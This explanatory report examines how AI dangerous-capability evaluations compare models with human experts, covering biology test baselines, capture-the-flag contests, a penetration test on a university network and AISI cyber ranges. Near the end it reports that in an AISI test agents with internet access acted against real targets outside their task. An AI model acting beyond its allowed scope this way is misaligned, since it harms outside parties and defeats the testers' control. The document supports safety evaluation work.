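Developers can't run a laboratory trial for every release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. If a model then proved more dangerous in a trial than on the benchmarks, the company could strengthen the model's safeguards, unless it had already published the weights.

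### What do developers report about the experts?

Many of the doubts about the VCT's human scores would be easier to settle if developers published more about the experts who took the test. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a developer to report who the experts were, how much time they had, what resources they could use and how they scored. For full credit, the developer must also describe how the experts were motivated, how long they spent on a typical question and how uncertain their scores are. It should disclose whether the experts answered only questions in their own field. These details belong in the developer's own report even if someone else ran the human test.

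A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. For example, a panel of experts could decide in advance which scores would be worrying. Comparing a model only with earlier models is riskier, because each increase can look small even when the absolute level is dangerous. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full credit for clearly describing a poor test.

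In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared three reports from that spring, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the standard. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria the researchers summarised, but none met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question or stated clearly what evidence would have changed its conclusions about risk.

The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But they acknowledge that the VCT scores are mismatched, because Gemini had to choose a single answer, while the experts had taken a harder version that required selecting every correct statement.

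The same choice of format hid progress in the o3 report. In the single-answer format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. In the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

Some newer reports are clearer about such differences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that it used only the VCT's text questions and left out the 172 of 279 questions that need images. The expert score it gives, 21.1%, is for the same text questions as the model's score. Its total of 279 also differs from SecureBio's 322, so "VCT" scores may not all come from the same set of questions.

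OpenAI now tests its models' dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to estimate an upper bound. This suits a test of danger, because underestimating a model is a worse mistake than overestimating it. SecureBio's summary of its GPT-5.5 tests gives the number of runs, the margin of error and the share of questions the model refused, but for the experts it mainly gives the percentage that the model outscored. Readers would need to know how many experts there were and how many questions each answered to judge how hard it was to outscore them all.

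## How do AI agents compare with human security experts?

An AI agent can do computer security work itself, so testers can give it the same task as a human expert and compare the results directly. In biology, by contrast, a test score is only indirect evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory with a model's help. Security testers have compared agents with the fastest team in a past competition, human teams in live contests, and professionals on a real network.

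Most of these tests are "capture the flag" challenges. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a program or on a server, and players have to find and use a weakness to reach it. A computer can check the answer at once.

### The fastest team's time

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from four competitions and rates the difficulty of each by its first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In the 2024 tests, no model working without hints solved a challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes.

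A first-solve time is the time of the fastest team among many, so that result doesn't mean the models could do 11 minutes of an expert's work. The contest that supplied 17 of the challenges had 4,493 teams, and the same challenge looks easier when more teams enter. Suppose a typical team needs four hours for a challenge, and about two-thirds of teams take between two and eight hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of 100 teams will take about 42 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 will take about 25.

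The recorded time can also be too long. For those 17 challenges, the researchers looked only at the eight teams that had solved everything and counted time from the start of the contest. If a team spent its first three hours on other challenges, those hours were included.

A first-solve time, like a time horizon, describes the task rather than the agent's speed. The 2024 agents also worked under different conditions from the humans. They used a text terminal, got 15 steps without hints and could see only their last three responses. When the researchers provided a terminal that stayed open between commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight challenges instead of seven, but GPT-4o, which often left out the character that submits a command, dropped from seven to four. The agents had no graphical interface, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well they would use one.

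The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. The human record is also the best of many attempts, so this rule is less generous to the model than it sounds. The report adds that the difficulty ratings do not always match how hard the challenges are for models.

First-solve times can roughly indicate an AI agent's skill at self-contained puzzles, but they are weak evidence of how much damage it could do in a real attack. A contest puzzle has a known solution and usually tests one skill, while a real attack may require many steps.

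### Live contests

A live contest lets people and agents start at the same time. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, opened to AI teams in March 2025. These are the results of the three agents that entered both:

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved | Rank |
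|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20th | 20 of 62 | 859th |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 21st | 5 of 62 | 2,496th |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 66th | 2 of 62 | 3,199th |

The AI vs. Humans competition lasted 48 hours, and 403 teams registered. Four of the seven AI agents that took part solved 19 challenges. CAI placed 20th, which put it in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge.

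The agents' developers put in very different amounts of work. CAI's team spent about 500 hours on its harness, another entrant spent 17 hours, and Palisade gave the standard Claude Code software new instructions. All three agents solved 19 challenges, so the contest was too easy to show which design was best. Speed broke ties. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), CAI was sixth overall after three hours, when its developers paused it. The other teams had another 45 hours to overtake it.

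Palisade had chosen challenges that an agent could complete without contacting other machines. In Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the challenges required such contact, and Palisade's harness was not designed for it. About 21 challenges did not require it, but Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only five in total, so the harness's limitation probably explains only part of the poor result.

CAI finished ahead of about 89% of the 8,129 human teams in Cyber Apocalypse, but anyone could enter, from beginners to professional players. The AI entrants weren't selected as the best either. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI for security testing, and none accepted, though one other startup entered on its own initiative.

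In AI vs. Humans, the agents worked about as fast as the leading human teams. Some members of those teams had years of experience and recognised the standard methods immediately. Human teams could divide the work among their members, so running several copies of an agent would not necessarily be unfair. The contests provide evidence that agents are skilled at competition puzzles, but less evidence about puzzles that require a connection to other machines. They didn't test whether an agent could find its way through a large network that was not known to have a weakness.

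### Ten professionals on a real network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a university network with about 8,000 machines. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and could spend up to ten hours actively working over four days. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

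Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of earning them. For example, a flaw worth 5 points for severity, 2 for finding and 5 for exploitation would earn 12 points if exploited, but 6 if only confirmed.

The table shows selected results from the 15 participants that found something:

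| Rank and participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2. ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3. Professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4. Professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7. ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11. Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
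| 15. CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but its second place depends on the scoring. The professional in fourth place found the most severe set of flaws but confirmed most without exploiting them. If confirmed flaws earned full credit, the ratings in the study's appendix would give that person about 150 points, the winner 139 and ARTEMIS 112. The instructions may have contributed to this difference, because the researchers told the agents to "find, exploit, and log" flaws but told the professionals to work as they normally would for a client.

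This scoring does not penalize false reports, though a client would have to pay someone to check each report. The better version of ARTEMIS submitted two invalid findings, and a penalty of three points for each would have dropped it to third place. The GPT-5 version submitted five findings that were wrong or duplicates, while the ten professionals together submitted two such findings out of 71.

ARTEMIS could work on several leads at once, using up to eight sub-agents at a time and nearly three on average. One professional noticed a promising server but never returned to it, while ARTEMIS investigated such leads immediately. The winning professional had the advantage of doing a lot of research before the official start.

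Working without a graphical interface both hurt and helped ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a machine that they could control through a web page, but ARTEMIS had trouble with the page and reported lesser problems instead. Modern browsers would not load the control page of another machine, an old server. The professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

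Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each at least once, which suggests it was worse at noticing the flaws than at exploiting them.

The harness mattered much more on the university network than in the Cybench puzzles. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent, which stopped after less than two hours. Two other agents refused the task. Testing only those two would have measured their refusals more than the underlying models' abilities.

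According to the paper's summary, certain versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which beat only half the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional on an average salary but less than the professionals in this study, who earned up to $200 an hour.

The study is better evidence of professional skill than the contests, though ten people and one run of each version are too few for a reliable ranking. The ranking matters less for claims about damage, because an attacker may need only one critical flaw, and every professional and both versions of ARTEMIS found at least one. Even the cheap agent in seventh place could be dangerous. However, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results don't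 show how much damage the professionals or the agents could do against an active defence.

### Tasks rated by human experience

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its cyber tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, while an expert-level task typically requires more than ten. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about 50% by late 2025. The first model to complete any expert-level task appeared in 2025. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks for Anthropic's model.

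These levels make the results easy to understand, but readers can infer too much from them. A task may require something that people usually learn only after ten years, without testing everything else they learned in that time. A model that completes 73% of such tasks therefore can't necessarily replace an experienced professional, and the figure does not mean that the model outperforms 73% of such professionals.

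A model's score also depends on its tools. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's harness, which raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved harness, the model needed about 13% as much text as before to reach a 25% success rate.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a real jump?

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each ability.

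Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit security flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and both models were near the top of several older tests. The index is good evidence of progress in exploiting flaws, but it compares models with earlier models, not with people.

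The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline (about 3.6 times as many). But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. If the organisations' spending on the search also rose to 3.6 times its earlier level, the new model would have found no more flaws per dollar than the old methods.

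User reports conflict. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But in curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find. Mythos Preview may also have missed difficult flaws. Researchers could test this by planting new flaws in a copy of the code and giving human experts, older models and Mythos Preview the same budget to find them.

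Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and rates the severity of flaws more accurately. That would save experts' time even if the model found no more flaws than before. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) stressed that people need to direct the models and check their results.

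### A network with no planted route

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that an agent has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the range had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but not that it could beat a good defence.

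AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, without human help. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

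This is stronger evidence about the damage models could do than a high rank in a contest, because the models had to find their own way into a better-protected network. A human baseline would help readers judge whether five hours is fast, but it is not needed to show that the models could do it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

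Giving agents realistic tool access can create risks. In an earlier cyber test, AISI gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its testing. These limits are sensible, but they may cause a test to understate the danger.

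### When models pass the experts

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed people on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Six tasks are too few to show how good a model is if it solves all of them. If they were a random sample of long tasks, a model that solves only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six. Two models that solve all six could also differ greatly on harder work.

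AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, because without the limit models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps models comparable with one another, but it makes the comparison with people less useful, because an attacker could pay for more tokens.

Longer tasks would help, but human baselines for them take a lot of expert time. Collecting three successful human times on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of work, or about 7,200 if half the attempts failed and the failures took as long. Few people could do the hardest tasks, so the baseline might depend on which of those people were available. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would go from 12-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in about eight months, and the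 new baseline would soon be out of date too.

Human defenders may become a more useful comparison than human attackers for testing how dangerous AI agents are. AISI says it plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. If experienced security staff monitored these networks, testers could measure how often the staff detected an agent and whether they stopped it before it reached its target. Such a test would remain informative even after agents had surpassed the best human attackers.
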